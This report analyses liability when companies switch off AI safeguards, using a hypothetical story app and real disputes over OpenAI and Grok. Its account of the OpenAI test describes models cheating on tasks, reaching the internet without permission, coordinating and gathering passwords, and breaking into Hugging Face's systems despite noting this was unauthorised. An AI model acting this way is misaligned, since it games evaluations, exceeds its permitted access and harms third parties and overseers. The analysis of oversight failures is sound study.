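# When companies deliberately remove AI safeguards: responsibility, corporate knowledge and proof of intent

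## Safeguards, the people who control them, and degrees of fault

A safeguard is any measure that limits what an artificial intelligence (AI) system will do, or that catches harm the system still causes. Companies add safeguards to chatbots, image generators and software agents, and sometimes remove them. If someone is then harmed, the cause may be that the system did what the company had set it up to allow, rather than misalignment (a model behaving in ways the people responsible for it did not intend) or misuse (a user turning the system to a harmful end). Who is held responsible, and how severely, depends largely on who controlled the safeguard and what they knew when they removed it.

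In a hypothetical case, a small company runs a story-writing app on a language model rented from a large AI firm. An output filter checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks dangerous ones. Users complain that the filter interrupts their thrillers, and a rival app without one is growing faster. The head of product switches the filter off, and sign-ups rise. Six weeks later, a user who has been writing a poisoning scene asks about her own medicine, takes the dose the app describes as safe, and ends up in hospital.

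The AI firm that trained the model is its developer. The story company is the deployer because it put the model into use and controls the settings. One organisation can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

### The layers of safeguards

The output filter was one layer among several, and different people control each of them.

| Layer | How it works | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Training teaches the model to decline certain requests | The developer; if the model is free to download, anyone able to retrain it |
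| System prompt | Standing instructions reach the model before any user writes to it | The deployer, within the developer's limits |
| Input and output filters | Separate classifiers score requests and replies, and block those above a threshold | The deployer for adjustable filters; the developer or cloud host for fixed ones |
| Monitoring | Software looks for signs of abuse across many conversations | Whoever runs the service |
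| Access limits | Age checks, vetting and account roles restrict who can use a capability or change a setting | Developer and deployer, each for its own customers |
| Human review | Staff read flagged material and decide what to do about it | Whoever employs the reviewers |

Users have little control over safeguards. They write the prompts and can change some of the model's default behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public rules for its models, separates defaults, such as tone, from hard rules that neither users nor deployers (which OpenAI calls "developers") can override. The hard rules mostly cover catastrophic risk, direct physical harm and breaches of law. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the rules before and after OpenAI revised them in October 2026 and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.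 The hard rules restrict everyone except OpenAI, which writes them and trains the models. The company that trains a model can refuse a change a deployer wants, but its own changes face no such check unless a law or its own policy supplies one.

Suppliers differ in which filters they turn on by default and how much control they give customers. Google's *Safety settings* describes adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to get round the safety rules. For recent Gemini models, all of these are off by default because Google relies on the model's own training for most uses. Protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, always run, and deployers cannot adjust them. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a guide to an older version of its cloud portal, filters for violence, hate, sexual content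 and self-harm block anything of medium or high severity by default. Any customer may relax them to block only high-severity content, but turning them off requires Microsoft's approval.

So the story company would have needed Microsoft's consent to switch off the filter on Microsoft's platform. On Google's platform, the filter might have been off already because the company never switched it on. Microsoft's filters grade content by severity, while Google's block it by the probability that it is unsafe. Google warns that content with a low probability score can still be severe, so a deployer who allows "low probability" material on its system has not chosen to allow only mild material.

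In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the Blog of the APA, the consultant Alexandra Frye argues that the deployer typically has decisive control over a system's goals, guardrails, monitoring and escalation. This is right about the story company's choice of product and audience but too strong about the safeguards, because the cloud host keeps control of some of them. Microsoft, for instance, runs its own abuse monitoring on customers' traffic, and its employees may review flagged prompts and replies.

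### Four forms of removal

Safeguard removal is an organisation's decision to switch off, weaken or leave out a safeguard that it had or knew it could have. This definition excludes malfunctions, such as a filter crashing. It also excludes cases where a company never learned of a filter, though the company may have been careless.

The plainest way to remove a safeguard is to switch it off, as the story company did. A company can also loosen a rule, by raising the threshold at which a filter blocks or by deleting the system prompt's instruction not to discuss doses. Loosening can be hard to see from outside. Microsoft lets a customer attach a different filter configuration to a single request, which overrides the general setting. A company could use this to exempt one group of users while leaving its main settings unchanged.

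A company may instead leave a known safeguard out of a new product or its internal work. OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026 it tested its models' hacking ability without the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity, and with models whose refusals it had reduced. The models broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A company can also release a version of a model that lacks the safeguard, such as an "uncensored" version or a downloadable copy that people can run without the filters around the company's own service.

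Many removals are legitimate. Google gives the example of a studio that writes video-game dialogue and accepts more "dangerous" content because the game calls for it. Models also refuse or lecture when they should not. OpenAI counts it as a violation of its rules if a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan demands an ethical justification. A service for adults can lawfully allow sexual material that a homework app should block. Security researchers need to know what a model can do without safeguards, and they sometimes need models that do not refuse. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, points out that open models, which audits find less safe, can help when closed models decline to cooperate on safety grounds. Companies may also remove filters to make a service faster. Microsoft puts the delay at roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds for each point at which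 its filters check the traffic.

The care a company takes when removing a safeguard matters as well as its reason, since OpenAI had a sound purpose for its test and a third party still suffered a break-in. Microsoft advises customers to start with strict settings, relax them only after confirming that the system behaves acceptably, attack their own configuration to find its weak points, and measure again after every change. Whether the company in the story is to blame, and how much, therefore depends on what its staff had tested, read and expected, which is still missing from the story.

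### The ladder of fault

Lawyers grade fault by the defendant's mental state, or *mens rea*. Hilbert sets out two scales, each running from most to least serious. In criminal law, the levels are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. In tort law, the civil law of injuries, they are intent, recklessness, negligence and strict liability, which requires no fault. The definitions of the criminal levels used here come from the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have drawn on.

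The head of product switched the filter off deliberately, whatever the degree of fault. The degrees differ in the company's state of mind about the harm. Hilbert compares the maker of an AI system to a maker of dice. Someone who makes a die with only one possible result knows what will come up, while someone who makes a fair die chooses the spread of results but no result in particular. A language model is like a die with an astronomical number of sides, and a company that removes a filter changes the odds without picking any one reply.

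A person acts **purposely** when the result is their conscious object. The story company would act purposely with respect to the injury if it wanted users to poison themselves, which hardly any business does. But its purpose could instead be to produce the reply. Suppose users had been asking for dangerous recipes and the company switched the filter off in order to supply them. If a statute forbids the material itself, as statutes do with sexual images of children, a company that sets out to supply it cannot defend itself by saying it wanted no further harm.

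A person acts with **knowledge** when they are practically certain that the result will follow. Suppose the company knows from its logs that the filter stopped one reply in 50,000, and that the app sends two million replies a day. It then knows that without the filter, about 40 dangerous replies will reach users daily. It is harder to say whether it also knows that someone will be injured. A firm that builds a long tunnel can be nearly sure that an accident will kill a worker, yet prosecutors do not ordinarily treat that death as a knowing killing. The company's position is worse if it chose the setting that Microsoft calls "annotate only" instead of switching the filter fully off, because the classifier then keeps labelling dangerous replies and the company receives the labels while the app delivers the replies. A company that suspects the truth and cancels a test to avoid confirming it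 may also count as knowing, under the doctrine of wilful blindness.

**Recklessness.** A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would act. The head of product would be reckless if she read a memo from the safety team about overdoses, thought an injury possible but unlikely, and went ahead to gain sign-ups. Her reason matters because the risk must be unjustifiable. A risk that is justifiable in a sealed experiment to find security holes can be unjustifiable when the gain is market share.

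Recklessness can carry a heavy penalty. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability and generative AI, recounts *People v. Knoller*, a California case about a woman whose two dogs killed a neighbour. People had repeatedly told her to muzzle and train the dogs, there had been about 30 earlier incidents, and she admitted that she could not control them. The California Supreme Court held in 2007 that the malice needed for second-degree murder requires awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life, but not a wish to kill. Few AI companies will have had warnings as specific as Knoller's, so her case is more useful for showing what kind of evidence matters than for predicting the likely outcome of a prosecution.

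**Negligence.** A negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed. In this version of the example, nobody at the story company ran a test or asked what the filter had been blocking. Ordinary carelessness is enough in tort, but the Model Penal Code again requires a gross departure from reasonable care. A supplier's published advice helps a court decide what a reasonable deployer would have done. Microsoft tells deployers to measure again after each change, so a company that measured nothing would be in an awkward position. The unpredictability of language models is not much of an excuse either. Chatbots are known to invent things confidently, and Frye argues in the Blog of the APA that a company has a duty to anticipate and monitor what it knows it does not know.

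Under **strict liability**, the court considers the product rather than the company's state of mind. In many US states, a plaintiff who alleges a defective design has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. Plaintiffs often struggle with this because they must imagine a safer product and prove that it would have worked. This is easier when a company has removed a safeguard. The story company, for example, had the safer design running the day before. It could still argue that the filter ruined the app for its proper use, or that software of this kind is not a "product". The law is unsettled on that last point, though Hilbert cites at least one decision that treated an entire AI chatbot as a product.

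### Civil, regulatory and criminal liability

The user who took the overdose can bring a civil claim. She has to show that the company more likely than not breached a duty to her and so caused her injury. Proving negligence is enough, or a defect if strict liability applies. If she wins, the company pays compensation, and a court may order it to change the app. In the United States she can also ask for punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. The memo to the head of product could therefore raise the award even though the injury is the same.

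Juries do make such findings against technology companies. Hilbert reports that the jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case about the design of social media for minors, found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" and awarded punitive damages on top of compensation. However, the US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, and most courts in continental Europe do not award them.

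Under regulatory liability, a company answers to a public authority, which can act before anyone is hurt. The authority usually has to prove only that the company broke a rule, and intent then affects the size of the penalty. Under the European Union's AI Act, authorities consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set a fine. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators can also order a company to change or withdraw a product. But a regulator cannot act unless a rule covers the company's conduct. Hilbert observes that US agencies have real powers only within their own sectors, and that the government institutes that test AI models cannot order a recall. No sector regulator oversees story-writing apps. The company would be most exposed to a consumer-protection agency, especially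 if its website still advertised the filter.

Criminal liability is the hardest to establish. Prosecutors must prove a forbidden act and, with rare exceptions, a guilty mental state, both beyond reasonable doubt. Most ordinary offences require knowledge, according to Just Security, and some regulatory offences require the defendant to have known that the conduct was unlawful. Recklessness is enough for certain offences, including some forms of homicide, so the memo would again be relevant if the user had died. Convicted individuals can go to prison, while companies face fines and court supervision. Juries have been reluctant to convict even with serious evidence. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives had known of the flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company.

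If the user had poisoned someone else with the app's help, prosecutors charging the company as an accomplice would have to show that it meant the crime to succeed. Knowing that some customers abuse its service is generally not enough. Just Security lists "intentionally configuring models to bypass safety filters" among the acts that could serve as evidence of that purpose, but that alone would rarely prove it. A company that switches a filter off for everyone, to win users, looks indifferent to crime, but it would look much more like a participant if it did so for a group of customers it knew to be fraudsters.

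## Telling a company's choice from a model's failure

The degrees of fault describe how blameworthy a decision was, so an investigator first has to establish that a decision caused the harm. This may be hard to tell early on. The story company's app described a dangerous dose as safe, and someone who reads only the conversation could reasonably report that the model got a fact wrong. Engineers who receive that report will try to make the model more accurate, but the head of product will still be able to switch off the next filter.

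### How existing classifications would file the case

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of 1,725 risks extracted from 74 earlier frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). It sorts them by cause on three scales, defined in *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (MIT AI Risk Initiative). The entity is the AI system or the humans whose decision or action produced the risk. The intent is "intentional" if the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and "unintentional" if it was unexpected. The timing is before or after deployment. Each scale also has an "other" option.

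The story company's case is hard to classify on these scales. A person switched off the filter and a model wrote the reply, so a clerk could defensibly record the entity as either human or AI. If the company's logs made injuries practically certain, the overdose was an expected outcome of pursuing its goal of sign-ups, and if nobody had thought about overdoses, it was unexpected. The intent scale has no category for recklessness. If the clerk chooses human, intentional and post-deployment, the company gets the same code as a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam letters, although the fraudster misused a system that someone else was running.

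The repository also sorts risks by subject, into 24 subdomains. A clerk could plausibly file the case under false information, unsafe reliance on AI or lack of robustness. "Competitive dynamics" comes closest to the company's motive, but it covers races between developers or states, not a decision at one firm. The classification matters outside MIT because the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harm, includes the MIT scheme among its taxonomies. That database takes its incidents from news articles, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). A news story about an overdose will seldom identify who changed a setting.

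The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, sorts risks into broader groups, none of which fits the story company's case. Misuse means someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm, which the company did not do. Malfunction means a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways, but a model without a filter is behaving as anyone would expect when it produces what the filter used to block. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment across society, and this was one app. The report describes its categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, so this gap is not an error.

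Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misuse as a user instructing a system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer", and misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm against that same intent. Neither definition applies when the developer itself decides to remove a safeguard, because both use the developer's intent as their standard. Someone classifying such a case would probably fall back on "mistakes", where a system causes harm without realising it. But the paper attributes mistakes mainly to the complexity of the real world, which is a poor description of a head of product removing a safeguard to compete with a rival.

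Two classifications consider the company's state of mind. *TASRA* (2023), which covers societal-scale harm, has a type called "willful indifference" for creators who allow harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates indifference from accidents and misuse, and applies it to companies that knowingly accept risks to protect revenue or market position. Because both categories depend on motive, they would miss a company that removes a safeguard carelessly or for a good reason. They could also include a company that removes nothing but keeps selling a product it knows is harmful. A category for safeguard removal would have to be defined by the act, with the motive determined later.

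### A test in three questions

An investigator can separate a company's choice from a model's failure by asking:

1. Did the system behave as configured?
2. Did someone with authority choose that configuration?
3. Was the harm foreseeable from it?

The configuration includes the settings, the system prompt and the choice of model. Nobody at the story company picked the sentence about the dose, but the settings allowed sentences of that kind, and that is enough to answer yes. An investigator can check how much removing the filter mattered by turning it back on and sending the same requests through the app many times. If the filter blocks the dangerous reply nine times in ten, removing it made most of the difference. If the filter almost never blocks the reply, the model's error is the main thing to repair.

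Authority means the power to make the change on the company's behalf. Intruders and employees who defy instructions lack it. Turning a safeguard off accidentally is not a choice, but a manager who discovers that it is off and leaves it off has made a choice.

In negligence law, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens need not be. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) relies on this rule in a proposal for governing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. One case it cites is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp in, and the explosion burned him. The House of Lords held that burns were foreseeable even though the explosion was not. Blycha and colleagues count an agent's unpredictability as part of the foreseeable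 risk. Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm, because a description as broad as "something goes wrong" would make everything foreseeable.

The table applies the questions to four hypothetical cases.

| Case | Behaved as configured? | Chosen with authority? | Harm foreseeable? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A travel firm tells its booking agent to get approval for any purchase above £500. The agent splits a £900 fare into two payments and buys it without asking. | No | Yes, but with the approval rule in place | Perhaps | Misalignment |
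| A contractor at a homework app mistypes a filter threshold, and sexual material reaches children. | Yes | No | Yes | Operating error |
| The story company switches off its filter to win users, and a user takes a dangerous dose. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safeguard removal |
| A hospital poisons unit gets its supplier to lift the filter on doses for its doctors, tests the result and tells them to check every answer. One doctor skips the check, and a patient falls ill. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safeguard removal, probably justified |

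The story company and the poisons unit get the same three answers because the test identifies a cause and doesn't assess blame. They differ in their reasons and in the care they took. The poisons unit needed frank answers about doses, limited them to doctors and tested the set-up first. The story company wanted sign-ups. The company behind the homework app may also be to blame, because it was careless to let a contractor change a child-safety setting without review.

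*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives a real example of a controlled removal. Anthropic reported low levels of misaligned behaviour in its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but warned that their hacking ability could do serious damage without safeguards. It therefore offered the less restricted Mythos only through a trusted-access programme. Although Anthropic viewed the model's behaviour favourably, it still had to decide who should have it without the usual limits.

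Foreseeability is easy to show when a company switches off a filter outright. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous doses exists because someone foresaw them. Asking whether the harm was foreseeable is more useful when the safeguard has little to do with the harm. If a recipe site drops its profanity filter and the model later gives bad advice on canning beans, the removal is probably irrelevant.

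### Whether removal deserves its own category

A separate category is useful in practice because a company's choice and a model's failure need different remedies. Retraining would help with the travel firm's agent, but the story company needs to bar its head of product from removing a safeguard alone, or replace that person. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that when people blame a failure on the model, they respond by adding a safeguard or tightening a threshold for the model, and the record omits the people whose judgment and intentions produced the failure. He wants incident reports to record who made the decision as well as what the model did.

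Singhal's example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. He observes that the tester is therefore the only human in the definition, which does not mention whoever prompted, deployed or configured the model.

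Other reporting schemes leave more room to report a decision to remove safeguards, but don't explicitly request it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a model report form with spaces for the deployment configuration and known safeguards, and tick-boxes for contributing factors such as "organisational context". A reporter could describe a switched-off filter there, or could tick the box without explaining the decision. The third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, commits developers to reporting the chain of events and a root cause analysis covering the system's outputs and the factors that contributed to them. Adding a question about which safeguards were off, who approved that and why would take little effort.

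The objection that safeguard removal is ordinary corporate wrongdoing is largely right about the courts. Manufacturers left guards off machines long before AI, and courts can grade the story company's fault under the existing law of negligence, product defects and recklessness without a new label. The objection is less persuasive about incident records and safety policies, where the label determines who investigates and what they change. DeBardeleben partly accepts a similar objection, that holding the organisation liable is already the whole answer, but replies that "who pays after failure" is a different question from what stops a harmful action beforehand.

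Another objection is that "alignment" will lose its meaning if it covers every bad decision by an AI company. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that future AI systems that faithfully pursue human goals would still create a substantial risk of catastrophe through human misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. We could not describe this trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse if we called a model misaligned for doing what its owner configured it to do. The MIT repository comes close to blurring the two, because its entry for misaligned systems includes conflict with "ethical standards" as well as with the goals of designers or users. But the objection defeats only a proposal to treat safeguard removal as a type of misalignment, not a proposal to give it a separate category.

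Singhal argues that a model never fails alone, because its judgment comes from the people who supplied its data, ranked its answers, wrote its principles and set its thresholds. He also recognises that training sometimes produces behaviour that none of them anticipated, and he would hold people accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. Without those limits, his argument would make every failure a company's choice. The questions about authority and foreseeability apply much the same limits.

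The most serious difficulty is that many incidents have more than one cause. A fraudster may exploit a filter that a company has switched off, or a model may misbehave in a way that a missing monitor would have caught. If investigators have to choose one category, the loudest party will influence the choice. Companies will tend to prefer "misalignment", which sounds like an unsolved scientific problem, and prosecutors will prefer "decision". Investigators should therefore be allowed to record several causes for one incident. They should also record safeguard removals by the poisons unit and the story company in the same neutral terms, because a label that sounds like an accusation would discourage legitimate testing and honest record-keeping.

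### OpenAI's July 2026 test as a mixed case

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is hard to classify because OpenAI's own account supports describing it as either the company's choice or the models' failure. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security holes. The models looked for the answers elsewhere instead of solving the tasks as intended, and between 11 and 13 July 2026 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, and that California alleges about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

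On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC for unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that it was the work of "rogue" AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively. He says it puts safeguards on its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while experimenting with and training models. He also alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight, broke its own internal policies, and "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the preceding weeks. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during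 testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). He said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously, and that since the incident it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Attorney General Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling his subpoenas. OpenAI describes as misalignment what Bonta describes as decisions.

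The two sides agree on much about the missing safeguards. In July OpenAI wrote that its deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, gives a fuller list of the missing safeguards. Besides the classifiers, the test lacked the system prompts and automatic review of actions that customers' versions have. It also lacked chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

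OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's production system prompt and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also found that its updated monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the monitors it had in July might have done worse.

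The reason OpenAI gave explains some of these omissions better than others. Refusals and classifiers would have stopped the models from attempting the tasks, which would have spoiled the measurement. But monitoring can run alongside a test without changing what the model does. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all evaluations that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July test, which suggests that this test could have been monitored too. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, so it knew that the safeguard existed. It is less clear whether anyone with authority decided to leave it out. OpenAI said it "did not extend" its safeguards to all internal evaluations, which could describe a decision or an oversight.

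OpenAI had not told the models to attack Hugging Face and had meant to keep them off the internet. It identifies four patterns of misalignment: the models cheated to get a better score, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and took on goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. Similar cheating had become more common during training, where it sometimes earned a reward.

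The configuration did not determine all of this behaviour. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that entering Hugging Face's systems was arguably unauthorised, but carried on. Others saw what was happening and declined to join in. DeBardeleben, relying on accounts from July, argued that "went rogue" misplaces accountability because the system never abandoned its assigned objective. He is right that OpenAI set the conditions, but the August findings weaken his reason, because some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and passwords for the group.

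The technical report OpenAI published in August describes several warning signs that bear on what the company could have foreseen. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The models were back on the internet the next day.

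OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from a rare and unexpected combination of events. It says the leaders handling the July outage did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication, but concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A court could reasonably find the harm foreseeable by 7 July, whether it defined that harm broadly or narrowly. If the harm is agents leaving their test environment without permission, OpenAI had already seen it happen. The warnings are less direct if the harm is a multi-day attack on another company, but a model that reaches the internet during a hacking test is an obvious danger to other people's computers.

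Foreseeability would not settle how serious the fault was. Bonta's phrase "ignored or missed" covers two states of mind, since people who ignore a warning have understood it and people who miss one have not. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) is similarly ambiguous when it announces that 15 states object to OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe. Inability might be negligence or no fault at all, while unwillingness is at least close to recklessness. Bonta and OpenAI also differ over how the company found out. Bonta says that, by its own account, OpenAI learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August reports, OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July led it to the connection a day later, after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16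 July.

The answers to the three questions therefore suggest that the company's choices and the models' failure both contributed to the damage. The models behaved as configured when they attempted dangerous hacking, but went against their configuration when they left the test. People with authority chose to drop the refusals and classifiers, but it is unclear whether they also chose to go without monitoring. If the models had stayed within the limits of their task, they would have done no damage, even without the safeguards. The same models would probably have done much less damage with the production prompts and monitoring.

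OpenAI's remedies follow the same division. To address the misalignment, it is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It is also writing clearer rules on who can halt a run and who can approve a restart. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule bears directly on the advice of 27 June, and retraining could not have supplied it. Bonta is asking for court orders against OpenAI's practices, restitution, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

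In November 2026, four nonprofit organisations, including Public Citizen, filed a broader lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies know their systems do not consistently act as intended, and know that no reliable method exists to control them. The nonprofits object to the companies building ever more capable systems at all. Doing so is a company's choice, but it is not safeguard removal, because the nonprofits claim the companies have no adequate safeguard to restore.

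## Two disputed cases: Grok's image generator and ChatGPT's self-harm rules

OpenAI and California mostly agree on which safeguards were missing from the July 2026 test. In two other disputes, the parties disagree about whether the company removed a safeguard. One concerns Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok produced sexualised images of real people when users of the social network X asked for them. The other concerns OpenAI's written rules for conversations about suicide, and the death in April 2025 of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had been confiding in ChatGPT.

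### How xAI opened and restricted Grok's image tools

xAI built Grok into X in December 2024. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* explains that premium subscribers could tag Grok in a post, ask it to edit a picture and get the result as a public reply. People now suing the company say that users quickly began giving it instructions like "Remove her clothes".

By August 2025 xAI also offered a "spicy" mode for explicit material. *Grok Lawsuit Alleges xAI has Intentionally Capitalized on Sexually Explicit, Non-Consensual AI* summarises a class action filed in January 2026, which alleges that this mode almost always showed women naked from the waist up, even when the user had not requested nudity. The plaintiffs give the example of a reporter who asked for images of Taylor Swift in August 2025 and received topless videos. If they are right, the mode produced nudity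 by default, without any trick by the user.

A second class action, filed in March 2026 by the plaintiffs' law firm Lieff Cabraser, alleges that xAI configured Grok's system prompt to assume "good intent" when users mentioned "teenage" or "girl". Both words are ambiguous, since a 19-year-old is a teenager and many people call adult women girls. xAI could therefore defend the instruction as a way to stop Grok refusing lawful requests about adults. But the instruction would also make Grok more likely to produce the image when a person's age is in doubt, which is especially dangerous if the user has uploaded a photograph of a schoolgirl. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so a court can check this allegation more easily than a claim about what executives wanted.

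In December 2025 xAI opened image generation to everyone on X, and requests to undress people surged. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days from late December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X in that period. The figure for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. The researchers judged by appearance who was a child, and their count does not show how many of the people depicted had consented.

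The plaintiffs in the January case say that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December and January and that up to 41 percent contained sexual imagery of women, which would be about 1.8 million. Their estimate of sexual images covers only women, while the campaign group counted everyone, so the two estimates do not necessarily conflict.

On 8 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Grok began answering requests with a message inviting users to subscribe "to unlock these features". The plaintiffs say that xAI monetised the abuse instead of stopping it, and Lieff Cabraser adds that the company advertised Spicy Mode as a premium benefit. Charging for a tool reduces the number of people who use it, and may deter some users because a payment can identify them. But subscribers could still ask for the same images.

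About a week later, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that the block covered paying users too. This was the first January measure to restrict the content itself. It suggests that xAI could have restricted such edits before it opened the tool to everyone, though the block might not have caught every attempt. CyberScoop reports that researchers easily obtained even more graphic material from Grok's main website, where a block on the X account would not necessarily apply.

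On 14 January Musk denied knowing of any "naked underage images" made by Grok and put the number at "literally zero", according to CyberScoop. The accusations were broader than his denial, and included images of adults and sexualised images of partly clothed children. Musk had also warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which puts the responsibility on users.

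### The Grok lawsuits and investigations

The plaintiffs in the January case accuse xAI of leaving out a safeguard. According to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026), they allege that the company knew of the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from the demand. Four people are now suing under pseudonyms. One, a woman from South Carolina, posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had altered it and published the result.

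In the March case, which concerns children, three plaintiffs learned that a man, since arrested, had turned real photographs of them into sexual images and videos and traded them online. Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* (2026) reports that they allege xAI "has made explicit content part of Grok's DNA" and contrast the company with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The comparison matters because a company that leaves out a protection its rivals use will struggle to claim it did not know the protection existed.

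The man in the March case used a phone app that, according to the plaintiffs, ran on technology licensed from xAI. xAI's January restrictions on X would not necessarily have affected such an app. For these plaintiffs, it matters more which safeguards xAI required or ran when it supplied Grok to other companies.

The two complaints also describe Grok's existing protections differently. The January plaintiffs accept that Grok had protections against child sexual abuse material but complain that women and girls did not get the same protection. The March plaintiffs say xAI had no safeguards against using photographs of real children. If the January account is right, xAI had already built a filter for one kind of illegal image when it decided how to treat the others.

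Several of the rulings so far concern where and how the cases proceed, not whether xAI is liable:

- In the January case, a federal judge in California ruled on 30 July that the plaintiffs could stay anonymous, as Mealey's' *Grok Deepfake Plaintiffs May Proceed Anonymously, Judge Says* (2026) reports.
- xAI then asked the court to pause that case during related criminal proceedings, or to move it to Texas under X's terms of service. The judge refused both requests in late September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.
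- A woman who sued in New York had less success. Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports that in July a judge there refused to hold up the transfer of her case to Texas.

xAI has also sued one woman for bringing her claim in New York, as Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* describes.

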